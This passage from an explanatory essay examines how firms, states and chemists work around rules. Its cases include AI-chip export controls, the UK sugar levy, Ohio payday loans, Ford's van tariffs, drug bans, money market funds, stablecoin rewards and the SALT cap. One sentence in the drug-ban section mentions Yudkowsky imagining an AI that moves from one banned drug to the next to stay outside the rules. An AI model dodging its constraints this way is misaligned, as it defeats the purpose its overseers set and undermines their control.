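The H20 was less clearly a loophole. It did arithmetic at about 15 percent of the speed of an H100, which made it much worse for training models, and to that extent the new rule worked. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and the speed of running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Whether the H20 defeated the rule therefore depends on whether the government wanted to keep China from training advanced models or from using them widely. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, but said three months later that it would grant them.

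In January 2026 BIS went further and stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's score. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, BIS now decides case by case, and the conditions include a 25 percent tariff, a volume cap and third-party testing. The government has chosen to allow any sale made under such a licence, so the seller is not exploiting a gap in the rule.

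Meanwhile the dispute had moved from what a chip can do to who uses it and where. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. BIS issued the reminder because it had moved the requirement into a later rule on worldwide chip sales, then announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

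A Chinese company could still rent computing time from someone else's data centre in Southeast Asia and train a model on chips that it never owned and that never entered China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole, and it fits the definition well. Renting is a more distant substitute than the A800 because the customer gave up owning the hardware and having it nearby. In return, the customer could use chips that Nvidia had not slowed down.

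On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule against the practice, saying that companies must not get round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). Data centres and chip exporters must now check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary saw an unusually high risk that buyers in these countries would pass chips on elsewhere. The rule therefore targets evasion, such as secretly shipping chips to China, as well as remote access. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain the licences, and it is too early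 to know what they will do instead.

### When the government wants bunching

Britain's levy on sugary soft drinks also has notches, and companies bunched just inside them too. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams but less than 8, and 24 pence a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. Going from 4.9 grams to 5 therefore added about six pence to the tax on a 330-millilitre can.

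The government gave two years' notice because it wanted manufacturers to change their recipes before the levy began. A.G. Barr cut the sugar in Irn-Bru, a popular Scottish drink, from 10.3 grams to 4.7 and replaced it with artificial sweeteners. On the eve of the levy, the Treasury said that more than half of manufacturers had reduced sugar since the announcement. It had also cut its forecast of first-year revenue from £520 million to £240 million, and presented the lower figure as a success. Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in the journal PLOS Medicine, estimated that by early 2019 the share of drinks above the 5-gram line was about 34 percentage points lower than it would have been without the levy.

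A chart of British drinks by sugar content would show a spike just below 5 grams, much as a chart of Ludlow's houses by number of windows shows one at nine. Both spikes are evidence that people responded to a threshold, but they are evidence of a loophole only if the response defeats the purpose of the rule. Bricking up a window did so because the house kept the value that Parliament was trying to tax, whereas reducing the sugar in a drink is what the sugar levy was meant to encourage.

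The levy could still reward changes that do little for anyone's health. A manufacturer that cuts a drink's sugar from 5.1 grams to 4.9 escapes the same charge as one that cuts it from 7.9 to 4.9. The two drinks look identical in the spike, so one needs the old recipes to tell which manufacturer removed more sugar. The government has decided to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028, which will put Irn-Bru back above it unless Barr changes the recipe again.

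## Legal categories and products redesigned to fall outside them

Many rules depend on a legal category instead of a number, as when a statute taxes trucks, licenses payday lenders or bans a drug. A seller can try to avoid such a rule by offering a product that does the same job for the customer but falls in another category. Categories have no numerical scale, so this avoidance can't be plotted as a spike near a threshold, and the evidence comes from court files, customs rulings and laboratory reports.

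The easiest way to move a deal into a different legal category is to relabel it, changing only its legal form. Friedrich (2020), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Intersection of Accounting Standards and Tax Laws*, describes one example, the synthetic lease. In substance, a company borrows money to obtain an asset, but it records the deal as a rental in its accounts, which keeps the debt off its balance sheet. For tax purposes, however, it counts as the owner and can deduct interest and depreciation.

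Redesign changes the product itself, usually only as much as needed to fall outside the rule, as when Chicago's stores switched to thicker bags. While relabelling costs little more than legal advice and a licence fee, redesign also requires materials and engineering time, and customers may notice the difference.

### Payday loans in Ohio

A payday loan is a small, unsecured loan that the borrower usually repays in one payment on the next payday. From 1995 a special law in Ohio let cheque-cashing businesses make such loans at 5 percent interest a month plus a fee. By 2008 the state had issued more than 1,500 licences, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Ohio Neighborhood Fin., Inc. v. Scott* (2014). That year the legislature repealed the law and passed the Short-Term Lender Act, which limited loans to $500, required a term of at least 31 days and capped the total cost, including fees,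 at 28 percent a year. Lenders opposed the repeal in a referendum that November and lost.

In 2014 no lender was registered under the new act. Most payday lenders had registered under one of two older statutes, the Small Loan Act or the Mortgage Loan Act. The Mortgage Loan Act of 1965 originally covered only second mortgages, but the legislature had since extended it to unsecured loans. It set no limit on the size or length of a loan, and it let lenders charge up to 25 percent annual interest plus fees.

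A chain called Cashland registered under the Mortgage Loan Act in August 2008. In December it lent Rodney Scott $500 for two weeks and charged him $45.16: $5.16 in interest, $10 for investigating his credit and $30 for setting up the loan. Including the fees, the annual rate was 235 percent. The new act would have limited the charge on a $500 loan to less than $12 for the minimum term of 31 days.

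Cashland's change was almost purely a relabelling. The trial court noted in *Ohio Neighborhood* that Cashland now called its payday loans "Short Term Finance Loans", and that Cashland's witness said the due dates followed borrowers' paydays even more closely than before. Cashland admitted that the old and new loans were similar, but said it now collected less in fees.

Scott did not repay, and Cashland sued him. A magistrate concluded that Cashland was using the Mortgage Loan Act as a pretext, and a divided appeals court held that the legislature had meant to stop all two-week loans. The Supreme Court of Ohio reversed the appeals court's decision in 2014. The Short-Term Lender Act prohibited anyone from making a "short-term loan" without a licence, but it defined a short-term loan as a loan made under the act. Cashland's loan did not comply with the act's limits on length and cost, so it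 was not a loan made under the act, and Cashland needed no licence. The act also prohibited subterfuge, but only by lenders with a licence, and no lender held one.

The court told the legislature to amend the law if it had intended something else. Justice Pfeifer agreed with the result but wrote separately because something about the case did not seem right. He asked whether the lobbyists were "smarter than the legislators" or legislative leaders had known all along that the bill would achieve nothing.

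The manager of one Ohio lender told the Journal-News' *Payday loans may help, but at what price?* that he did not see a loophole, since the Mortgage Loan Act had been in force for a while. Bill Faith, who campaigned for the 2008 law, told the radio station WCBE (2014) that the vast majority of legislators had expected a crackdown. The manager was right that the older licence was openly available, but it was a loophole by the definitions used here because it let lenders go on making the expensive two-week loans that the legislature and the voters had just rejected. The Supreme Court pointed out that the legislature had left the practice alone for more than five years, but, as with carried interest, inaction is weak evidence of what legislators want.

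The 2008 law had some effect. Cashland closed 43 branches in Ohio because of the repeal, and WCBE reported that several other shops also closed. But counts of shops and licences do not measure how much Ohioans borrowed or what they paid.

In 2018, when there were still no lenders licensed under the 2008 act, the legislature rewrote it. *Sub. H.B. 123*, an analysis Napolitano and Parker wrote for legislators while they were considering the bill, explains how it closed the other routes. Lenders with either of the older licences could no longer make a loan of $1,000 or less, or one lasting a year or less, or do anything to evade that restriction. Because either feature is enough to bar a loan, a lender cannot avoid the ban by lending $1,100 for two weeks or $500 for thirteen months. The bill also stopped loan brokers from arranging similar credit for a fee.

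The same bill made the short-term licence worthwhile for lenders. On a $500 loan repaid in three monthly instalments, the 2008 cap allowed about $23 in charges. The new rules allow roughly $123, because a lender can add a $30 monthly fee and a $10 origination charge. Six of Scott's two-week loans, taken consecutively over twelve weeks, would have cost $271. In terms of the choice model, Ohio removed the substitute and raised the value of honest business at the same time.

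The state must also publish the number of borrowers, the number of loans and the average charges each year. But litigation continued. In *Insight Capital v. Williams* (2022), heard by an Ohio court, the arguments about the amended laws resembled those in Scott's case, and neither side could cite a controlling precedent.

### Ford's rear seats

The United States charges a duty of 2.5 percent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25 percent on vehicles for transporting goods. On a van worth $20,000, the difference is $4,500. In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van built in Turkey. Customers could order a passenger version or a cargo version with no seats behind the front row, but every van entered the country with rear seats.

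Before the cargo versions left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats and seat belts, bolted a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. On some vans they also replaced side windows with solid panels. Removing the seats took less than a minute, and nobody reused them.

The Federal Circuit's appeal decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) gives an unusually detailed history of a legal substitute. At first, the cargo vans had rear seats much like those in the passenger version. Ford then removed the head restraints and the folding mechanism. Later it took out four of the seven wires that supported the passenger's back, chose a cheaper fabric and stopped painting the metal frame. Its engineers concluded that the new fabric and the missing wires did not affect compliance with safety standards, but Ford did no consumer testing. It also considered attaching some windows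 with tape so that they would come off more easily, but decided against it.

Customs specialists in Baltimore noticed that Ford was declaring vans as passenger vehicles and converting them immediately afterwards, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013). The agency ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford challenged the ruling and won in the Court of International Trade in 2017. Under a long-established rule, officials classify goods by their condition on arrival, and these vans arrived with seats. The court considered Ford's practice legitimate "tariff engineering".

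The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2019. It took "principally designed" to refer to the maker's main intention, so it could consider Ford's plans before import as well as the van itself. Much of the van's structure favoured Ford. It had the chassis of the Focus passenger car, windows in the sliding doors and no barrier behind the front seats. But before Ford built these vans, it had hired a contractor to remove all their rear seats. It advertised them as cargo vans, and its own market research had found that the Transit Connect had little appeal for personal use. The court called the rear seats a "sham". It did not need to decide the government's other argument, that the seats were a disguise, which would have been a separate ground for charging the higher duty.

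The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2020). In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* notes that liability has not been determined. Ford told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with much of the government's account, according to The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

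### Why Cashland won and Ford lost

Both the Ohio and the federal courts based their decisions on the words of a statute, although the Ohio decision may seem to follow the letter of the law and the federal one its purpose. The statutes were worded differently. The federal phrase "principally designed" refers to an intention, so Ford's contracts and brochures were relevant. Ohio defined a short-term loan only by the statute under which the lender made it, so neither the loan's features nor Cashland's motives could bring it within the definition.

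Cashland also had explicit permission under the Mortgage Loan Act, which let registered lenders charge the rates it allowed "notwithstanding any other provisions" of Ohio law. State regulators had long allowed single-repayment loans under the Act. Ford had no such permission, so its vans had to qualify as passenger vehicles on the facts, and many of the facts against it came from its own engineering records. Relabelling a product leaves less evidence of this kind because it requires no design work.

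Both results were uncertain beforehand, since the lower courts had decided the other way. As in the situation Partnoy describes, both companies used a substitute that carried some risk of a penalty. Ford's van turned out not to be a legal substitute, although it had worked as one for several years. Each cut to the rear seats saved Ford money, but it also made the van a little more like the cargo van Ford was going to sell, and so easier to challenge in court. When a legal category depends on what a product is for, the closest and most profitable substitutes are also the most open to legal challenge.

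### Three ways to define a drug

Governments have tried several legal definitions to cover new psychoactive substances, drugs that chemists design to imitate controlled ones such as cannabis or heroin. British shops used to sell them openly as "legal highs".

The simplest drug laws ban substances by name, and *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) shows that such laws can give little protection. It compares the dates of drug laws in Britain and in China, the main producer, with the drugs that toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. In 2018 China banned the synthetic cannabinoid (an imitation of cannabis) that appeared most often in that year's deaths. Toxicologists found it 50 times in 2018 and 5 times in 2019. They found three similar drugs 4 times in total in 2018 and 49 times in 2019.

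Two of those three then came under international control. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* reports that seizures of the third increased during 2020, and detections in the British records rose from 11 in 2019 to 41 in 2020. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that moves from one banned drug to the next in much this way.

A legislature can instead ban a whole chemical family by describing the structure its members share. Germany did this in 2016 and extended the law in 2019, listing the parts from which chemists usually assemble synthetic cannabinoids and banning the combinations. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that new variants then appeared with unusual parts the law had not described. The paper still attributes a decline in the number of new substances reported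 in Europe, to 46 in 2020, mostly to laws of this kind. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted 50 new substances in 2025, so if these laws did cause the decline, their effect has levelled off. The total number of substances the agency monitors has risen from 830 to 1,050. In these figures, a drug that one laboratory saw once counts the same as a drug that thousands of people take.

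The clearest fall in the British records followed China's ban on families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021. Toxicologists detected these drugs 112 times in 2021 and 14 times in 2022. British law already covered them, with little apparent effect. Eleven of the 14 detections were of substances China had banned, which suggests old stock, another source or evasion. The other three involved two substances outside the Chinese definition, so legal substitutes existed within about a year and a half of the ban but had hardly spread.

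One possible reason for the fall is that a family ban makes the next variant harder to design, which raises the redesign cost in the choice model. Another is that laboratories were not yet looking for the newest variants. Rock and colleagues warn that screening differs between laboratories and that other changes in the drug market may have contributed.

Banning a whole family of drugs can also lead people to substitutes from a different family. China banned the relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as a family in 2019. Nitazenes, a separate family of strong opioids, became widespread in Britain in 2023. Rock and colleagues cite research linking the arrival of nitazenes to the restrictions on fentanyl's relatives and to a shortage of heroin from Afghanistan. Britain and China both banned nitazenes as a family in 2025.

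### Britain's ban by effect

The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, covers any substance that, by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, "affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state", whatever its name or chemical structure. Making, importing or supplying one for people to consume is a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but possessing one is an offence only in a custodial institution. One of the government's aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which a slightly different drug appeared after each ban.

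Open sales ended. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that within six months police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold these drugs and another 31 shops that had closed. Use among adults fell considerably, but new drugs kept arriving. Government laboratories identified four substances new to Britain in each of the two years to March 2015, and eight in each of the next two. They collected most of the last year's samples after the act took effect. The numbers are small, and the laboratories drew on different sources each year, so it is unclear from these figures whether the act slowed the arrival of new drugs.

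Chemists continued to invent psychoactive substances even after a ban covered all of them, and the Home Office suggests two reasons. First, the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which lists drugs by name and chemical family, carries heavier penalties than the ban, so selling a drug outside its lists is still illegal but brings a lighter sentence. Second, producers sell to many countries, and a new variant may be a legal substitute in some of them.

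Within Britain, avoidance largely gave way to evasion. In the year before the act, 25 percent of users in a household survey had got their most recent supply from a shop, compared with 13 percent the year after. The share who got it from a stranger rose from 2 to 8 percent. (The later survey also counted nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which may account for part of the change.)

Rock and colleagues suggest that some users went back to cocaine, which is more dangerous than some of the drugs they gave up. Toxicologists detected cocaine 502 times in 2015 and 1,779 times in 2022. But detections had already almost doubled between 2012 and 2015, before the act existed, and the Home Office found too little evidence to say whether the general population had switched to other drugs.

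### Name, form and function

A category can depend on what a thing is called, how it is made or what it is for. The table compares these definitions using the cases above.

| Basis of the definition | Examples | Main way out | Certainty | Harmless things caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ohio's 2008 act; lists of named drugs | Use another licence or a similar drug | High | Very few |
| Form | Ohio's 2018 limits on size and length; chemical families | Build the product differently | High, for those with the expertise | Some |
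| Function | "Principally designed" in the tariff; Britain's 2016 act | Fit an exemption, or break the law | Lower, especially for new products | Many, unless the law exempts them |

When a law defines products by name, sellers can check the list before they act, and a list of dangerous drugs covers little else. But such definitions are very easy to escape.

Rules that define a product by its form also cover things that nobody has shown to be harmful. Under Ohio's 2018 rules, none of the three licences allows a loan of $1,500 over six months, because it is too large for one and too short for the others. When Britain banned a further group of synthetic cannabinoids by family in December 2016, it had to make exceptions for several compounds with medical uses. Drafters need to know what else shares the form, and they may not find out until somebody complains.

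Defining a legal category by a product's function makes it harder to predict how the product will be classified. Since the Ford ruling, an importer of passenger vehicles can no longer learn the duty just by inspecting the vehicle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and a manufacturers' association argued that the judges had upended settled principles and made duties uncertain. That overstates the decision's reach, because the Federal Circuit described the passenger-vehicle category as one of a very limited number where intended use matters in this way.

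In Britain, prosecutors must prove that a substance is psychoactive. If a drug is new, somebody commissions laboratory tests, and the police then have to decide whether to pursue the case. Rock and colleagues list one substance from a 2022 death that did not count as banned under the 2016 act because nobody had yet proved its effect. A seller can therefore still gain some time with a new variant, even when the law bans drugs by their effect.

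Read literally, the British definition also covers coffee, beer and cigarettes, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, food and medicines, along with activities such as health care and research. By 2018 the Home Office knew of no exempt trade that the act had harmed. But sellers can try to fit their products into any of these exemptions. Several people accused of selling nitrous oxide argued that it was a medicinal product. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical purposes and that the sellers intended purely for recreation. It also said that courts must decide case by case whether a product is medicinal, so earlier rulings may not settle the question for another product with a plausible medical label.

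## Repeated rounds of rule and workaround

Ohio's legislature had to write its payday loan law twice, and the US Commerce Department has revised its chip controls several times since 2022. Edward Kane, an American economist who studied banking, thought regulation normally follows this pattern. In articles from 1977 and 1981, he described a cycle he called the regulatory dialectic. The government restricts a profitable activity, firms develop a substitute that the rule does not cover, and the government extends its rules to the substitute, which sets off the next round.

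Kane borrowed the idea from Hegel's philosophy, in which a thesis provokes an antithesis and their conflict produces a synthesis, which becomes the next thesis. In Kane's version, the thesis is the rule, the antithesis is avoidance and the synthesis is the revised rule. Regulators and firms each pursue their own aims, guess how the other will behave and respond with a lag. Kane (2013) writes in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* that firms avoid new rules quickly and inventively, while re-regulation usually takes a long time.

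Regulatory arbitrage is one step in this cycle. The choice model described earlier predicts what a firm will do under a fixed rule. Kane's theory adds a rule-maker who reacts, often under political pressure after something has gone wrong. Kane also saw that regulation changes which inventions are worth making. An unregulated firm develops a new product because it works better or costs less, while a regulated firm may develop a slightly worse one to escape a rule.

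### Interest on business deposits

From 1933, American law banned banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. Congress believed that competition for deposits had contributed to the reckless lending of the 1920s. Regulators also capped the interest on savings accounts, and the caps were below market rates for much of the period from 1966 to 1979.

Money market funds, which first appeared in 1971, offered savers a way round both restrictions. A money market fund pools investors' cash, buys short-term debt and passes on the interest after taking a fee. Its managers try to keep each share worth one dollar, so investors can treat it much like a bank account. Because the funds were legally investment companies, the limits on bank interest did not apply to them, and depositors moved large sums out of the banks.

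Congress responded by loosening the old rule instead of extending it to the funds. In 1980 it began phasing out the caps for most accounts, and in 1982 it created a new type of bank account to compete with the funds. Households, non-profit organisations and governments could now earn market interest at a bank. The ban on interest for businesses' demand deposits stayed in force until 2011, so banks could offer businesses only free services in its place.

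A company with millions in idle cash therefore had good reason to move it out of the bank. The bank could not pay the company interest, but its holding company could sponsor a money market fund that did. The customer stayed with the same corporate group, which earned a fee and paid no deposit insurance premiums on the money.

Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues (2024) traced this substitute in *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds*, using a database that covers more than 90 percent of the relevant funds. They studied prime institutional funds, which serve companies and other large investors and buy private as well as government debt. Banks sponsored 0.7 percent of this market in August 1987 and about half of it a decade later.

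If the interest ban drove this growth, the banks with the most business deposits to lose should have been the most likely to start a fund. Between 1988 and 1999, 44 bank holding companies entered the market and 1,456 did not. Banks do not report business deposits separately, so Jacewitz and colleagues used deposits that earned no interest as a proxy. They excluded banks that were later acquired and matched the rest on size and capital. In this sample, each one-percentage-point increase in the ratio of these deposits to assets was associated with a rate of entry about 5 percent higher. Holding companies with a ratio five points higher also sponsored 35 to 40 percent more funds.

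The result fits Kane's theory, but the ban covered every bank, so there was no comparison group of banks free to pay interest. Banks with many business customers might have opened funds even without the ban, since businesses are the customers who buy them. The ban cost depositors more when market rates were high, but banks were no more likely to open funds at those times, even though the three-month Treasury bill rate ranged from over 9 percent to 2.75 percent. Jacewitz and colleagues find this surprising, and point out that even 2.75 percent is well above zero.

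In September 2008 a large fund called the Reserve Primary Fund collapsed, and investors rushed to withdraw from others like it. The Treasury then guaranteed the funds, which had paid nothing for this protection. Jacewitz and colleagues estimate that regulators took about 30 years to discover the danger that the rules of the early 1980s had created.

Two changes then made sponsoring these funds less attractive to banks. New international standards (Basel III) led American regulators to require banks to hold a dollar of easily sold assets for every dollar they had contractually committed to their funds, compared with 25 cents for every dollar of uninsured business deposits. Congress also repealed the interest ban, and from 21 July 2011 banks could pay interest directly on business deposits.

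Neither change applied to sponsors that were not banks, so their funds provide a comparison. Of the 115 prime institutional funds open in January 2010, banks sponsored 45 and others sponsored 70. By July 2013 the bank-sponsored funds had fallen by 36 percent, to 29, and the others by 19 percent, to 57. (The paper's fullest regression covers only some of the funds. It reports an 11 percent higher likelihood of exit for bank-sponsored funds, but the coefficient works out at about twelve times the rate, so the simple counts are a safer guide.)

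Later reforms provide a check on this comparison because they applied to every sponsor. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules, effective from October 2016, that required the share price of prime institutional funds to move with the value of their assets. The rules also allowed the funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. This time, Jacewitz and colleagues found no difference between banks and other sponsors in how often they closed funds, as expected if the earlier difference came from the rules for banks.

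However, the repeal's effect is hard to isolate because the interest ban ended in mid-2011, just as fears about European government debt led investors to pull more than $170 billion out of prime funds in two months. Jacewitz and colleagues also could not trace money from the funds into bank deposits, where the repeal should have sent much of it.

The end of the interest ban can explain only part of the collapse in bank-sponsored prime institutional funds, which held more than $600 billion at their peak in 2009 and $51 billion at the end of 2016. Part of the peak came from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, whose funds were reclassified as bank-sponsored when the firms came under bank holding companies around the end of 2008. By 2013 the bank-sponsored funds had lost only 28 percent of the roughly $600 billion they held in 2010. Most of the fall came in the next three years,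 when all sponsors were preparing for the SEC's reforms.

Jacewitz and colleagues describe the closures and the shift into funds that hold mainly government debt as a second round of circumvention, which stretches the word. A bank that closed its fund and paid interest on deposits was doing what Congress had just allowed, and investors who moved to government funds were choosing safer assets, as the regulators wanted. If both the growth of a substitute and its disappearance count as avoidance, Kane's theory fits almost any history. The comparison between banks and other sponsors is better evidence because its result could have contradicted the theory.

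### Rewards on stablecoins

Jacewitz and colleagues suggest that the next substitute may be stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually one dollar each. Like money market funds, stablecoins offer a steady price and have suffered runs. The three largest grew from less than $10 million in 2016 to almost $150 billion at their peak in 2022, while prime institutional funds held far less than they once had. Jacewitz and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from this, since many people held stablecoins to trade other cryptocurrencies, which is a different use from storing a company's spare cash.

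The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, brought stablecoins under federal rules. An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins, in assets such as bank deposits, short-term Treasury bills and government money market funds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These reserves earn interest, but the act forbids the issuer to pay holders interest or yield "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of the stablecoin (quoted in a letter to regulators from the Financial Services Forum, a group representing large banks).

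The ban names only issuers. Circle issues the stablecoin USDC and shares revenue with Coinbase, an exchange where customers buy and hold USDC. Coinbase can then pay those customers a "reward". In October 2026 it was offering up to 3.5 percent a year on USDC, while the average American savings account paid 0.38 percent, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026).

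Banks object that customers will move their savings to the exchanges, leaving less money for loans. Some consumer groups side with the banks because stablecoins have no equivalent of deposit insurance. In *Bad information about stablecoin rewards is running rampant*, Shirzad (2026) replies that the campaign to restrict rewards relies on false claims. He is Coinbase's policy chief, so both sides have money at stake.

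In February 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and some stablecoin issuers, proposed to presume that an issuer had breached the ban if it had an arrangement to pay yield to a related company and that company had one to pay yield to holders merely for holding, using or keeping the stablecoin (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The issuer could then have tried to prove otherwise. Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identifies two arrangements the proposal was aimed at, Circle's with Coinbase and Paxos's with PayPal. The agency that insures bank deposits proposed a similar presumption, and Consensys, a cryptocurrency software company, objected that the act bans payments by issuers only.

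The OCC dropped the presumption from its final rule, published on 21 October 2026. Press accounts differ on what the rule allows. ABC News reported that exchanges could go on passing interest to customers, case by case. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that they could not pay customers simply for holding stablecoins, but might pay for other activities, such as lending them to a pool that traders use to swap one coin for another. If Roll Call is right, an exchange needs to tie the reward to some activity, which is a small redesign, though how small will depend on the cases the OCC decides.

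The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the act, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The industry and its regulators have gone through a full round of workaround, proposed fix and retreat before the ban has started. The Federal Reserve is still working on rules for the issuers it supervises and asked for comments on two proposals in September.

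A bill called the Clarity Act would go further than the OCC did. It would let regulators permit rewards only if they are not "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit, and let them stop even permitted payments if small banks lost a damaging amount of deposits. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). Williams (2026), in *What comes next for banks in a post-CLARITY Congress*, judged that the vote had probably ended the bill's chances in this Congress, though a lawyer quoted by Roll Call still saw room for a slimmer version before January.

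Whether the rewards are a loophole depends on what Congress intended. The American Bankers Association sees a clear intent to protect local lending, and a ban does little to protect it if an exchange can pay the same interest that the issuer may not. The Blockchain Association, which represents the cryptocurrency industry, says that the presumption went beyond what Congress intended. The narrow wording ("solely", and the mention of issuers alone) could be an oversight or the result of a compromise.

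The stablecoin ban is also a new rule rather than a fix to the old one, since businesses have been able to earn interest on bank deposits since 2011. Banks, which sponsored the interest-paying substitute in the 1990s, are now asking the government to close down a different one.

### The cap on state and local tax deductions

Americans who itemise their deductions can subtract state and local taxes from their federally taxable income. The tax act of December 2017 capped this deduction at $10,000 a year. Many well-off residents of high-tax states, such as New York and New Jersey, had been deducting far more. The cap made state taxes more expensive for these residents, so the state governments themselves designed workarounds.

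Within months, several states had invited residents to give money to public funds for schools or health care in return for a credit against their state or local taxes. The $10,000 cap did not apply to the federal deduction for charitable gifts, so residents could avoid it if their payments counted as gifts. New York's credit was 85 percent of the gift. The table shows the result for someone who gave $10,000, was already over the cap and paid federal tax at 37 percent.

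| | Full deduction | Deduction under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to the state fund | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| State tax credit | +$8,500 | +$8,500 |
| Amount deductible from federal income | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Federal tax saved | +$3,700 | +$555 |
| Net result for the donor | +$2,200 | −$945 |

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in May 2018 that it would act, and issued its final rule in June 2019. Donors must now subtract the state credit from the gift before deducting the rest, unless the credit is 15 percent or less of the gift. This follows an older principle that a payment is a gift only to the extent that the giver gets nothing back. The same principle applies to mandatory donations for season tickets. As the last row shows, the rule turned a gain of $2,200 into a loss of $945, so donors no longer had a tax reason to use the arrangement. The rule also reduced the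 federal deduction for people who used older state credits unrelated to the cap, such as those for gifts to private-school scholarships.

Connecticut tried a different method in 2018 by taxing partnerships and S corporations directly and giving their owners an offsetting credit. The owners of these businesses normally pay the federal income tax on the profits. Under Connecticut's method, the business deducts the state tax as an expense before it reports profit to its owners, so the cap on individuals' deductions does not apply.

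Suppose a partner's share of the profits is $1 million, the state taxes income at 6 percent, and the partner's property taxes already use up the $10,000 federal limit on deducting state and local taxes. If the partnership pays the $60,000 of state income tax, the partner's federal taxable income falls by $60,000, which saves about $22,000 at the top rate. The state collects about the same amount either way. An employee with a $1 million salary in the same state saves nothing, because a salary does not pass through a partnership.

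In November 2020 the IRS announced that it would accept these taxes. The decision had some support from Congress, whose negotiators had written in a footnote to their report on the 2017 act that taxes on the business itself would still reduce the owners' income. But states then created new taxes for the purpose and refunded them to owners through credits, which the footnote had not mentioned. More than 30 states eventually adopted such a tax.

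In May 2025, the House passed a bill that would have stopped many professional firms, such as law and medical practices, from using the workaround. The final act, signed in July, did not include this restriction. It raised the individual cap to $40,000 for 2025, with small annual increases until 2029 and a return to $10,000 in 2030. The higher cap shrinks for people with incomes above $500,000 and falls to $10,000 at $600,000, so the richest partners have as much use for the workaround as before.

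Legislators considered restricting the entity-level tax but dropped the restriction when they rewrote the cap. As with carried interest, this makes the tax hard to call a loophole now, even if it was one in 2018, though it is still a legal substitute.

### Whether the rounds converge

Kane thought the rounds would go on indefinitely. He calls the dialectic a game with "no stationary equilibrium", in which regulators are always trying to catch up. In the choice model, however, regulators can stop patching the rule once every remaining workaround is worth less than honest business. The rounds in the histories above ended in several ways, and the rule succeeded in only some cases.

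Congress repealed the ban on deposit interest 78 years after enacting it. Repeal immediately removes the reason for a workaround, as the end of the window tax in 1851 did for bricking up windows, but the government also gives up the rule's purpose. That may be sensible if the rule was doing little good. By 2011 companies had been earning interest on their cash for decades, and the ban's main effect was to push that cash out of insured banks and into funds that could suffer a run.

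The government accepted the workaround to the deduction cap, which also stops the rounds but changes whom the rule restrains. High-earning partners can now deduct their state income tax in full, while employees on the same income cannot. Kane argues that officials are reluctant to take away a popular workaround, which gives its users something like a squatter's right. His example is a service that splits a large deposit among many banks, so that each piece falls below the limit on deposit insurance and one customer can insure up to $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined.

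The charitable credits ended because an IRS rule made them unprofitable. The rule reduced the deduction by whatever the donor received in return, rather than listing the funds that states might set up, so a state could not escape it by renaming the fund or raising the credit. The IRS acted within months of the credits' creation, whereas the repeal of the deposit-interest ban came 40 years after the first money market fund. The IRS could rely on a principle already in tax law and needed no vote in Congress, so regulators need not be as slow as Kane describes.

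Even so, the patch ended the rounds only for some taxpayers. Employees had no other workaround worth using, and most of them paid the tax, while business owners could use the entity-level tax. A series of workarounds can therefore end for one group and continue for another, and the group with more ways to rearrange its affairs will usually be richer.

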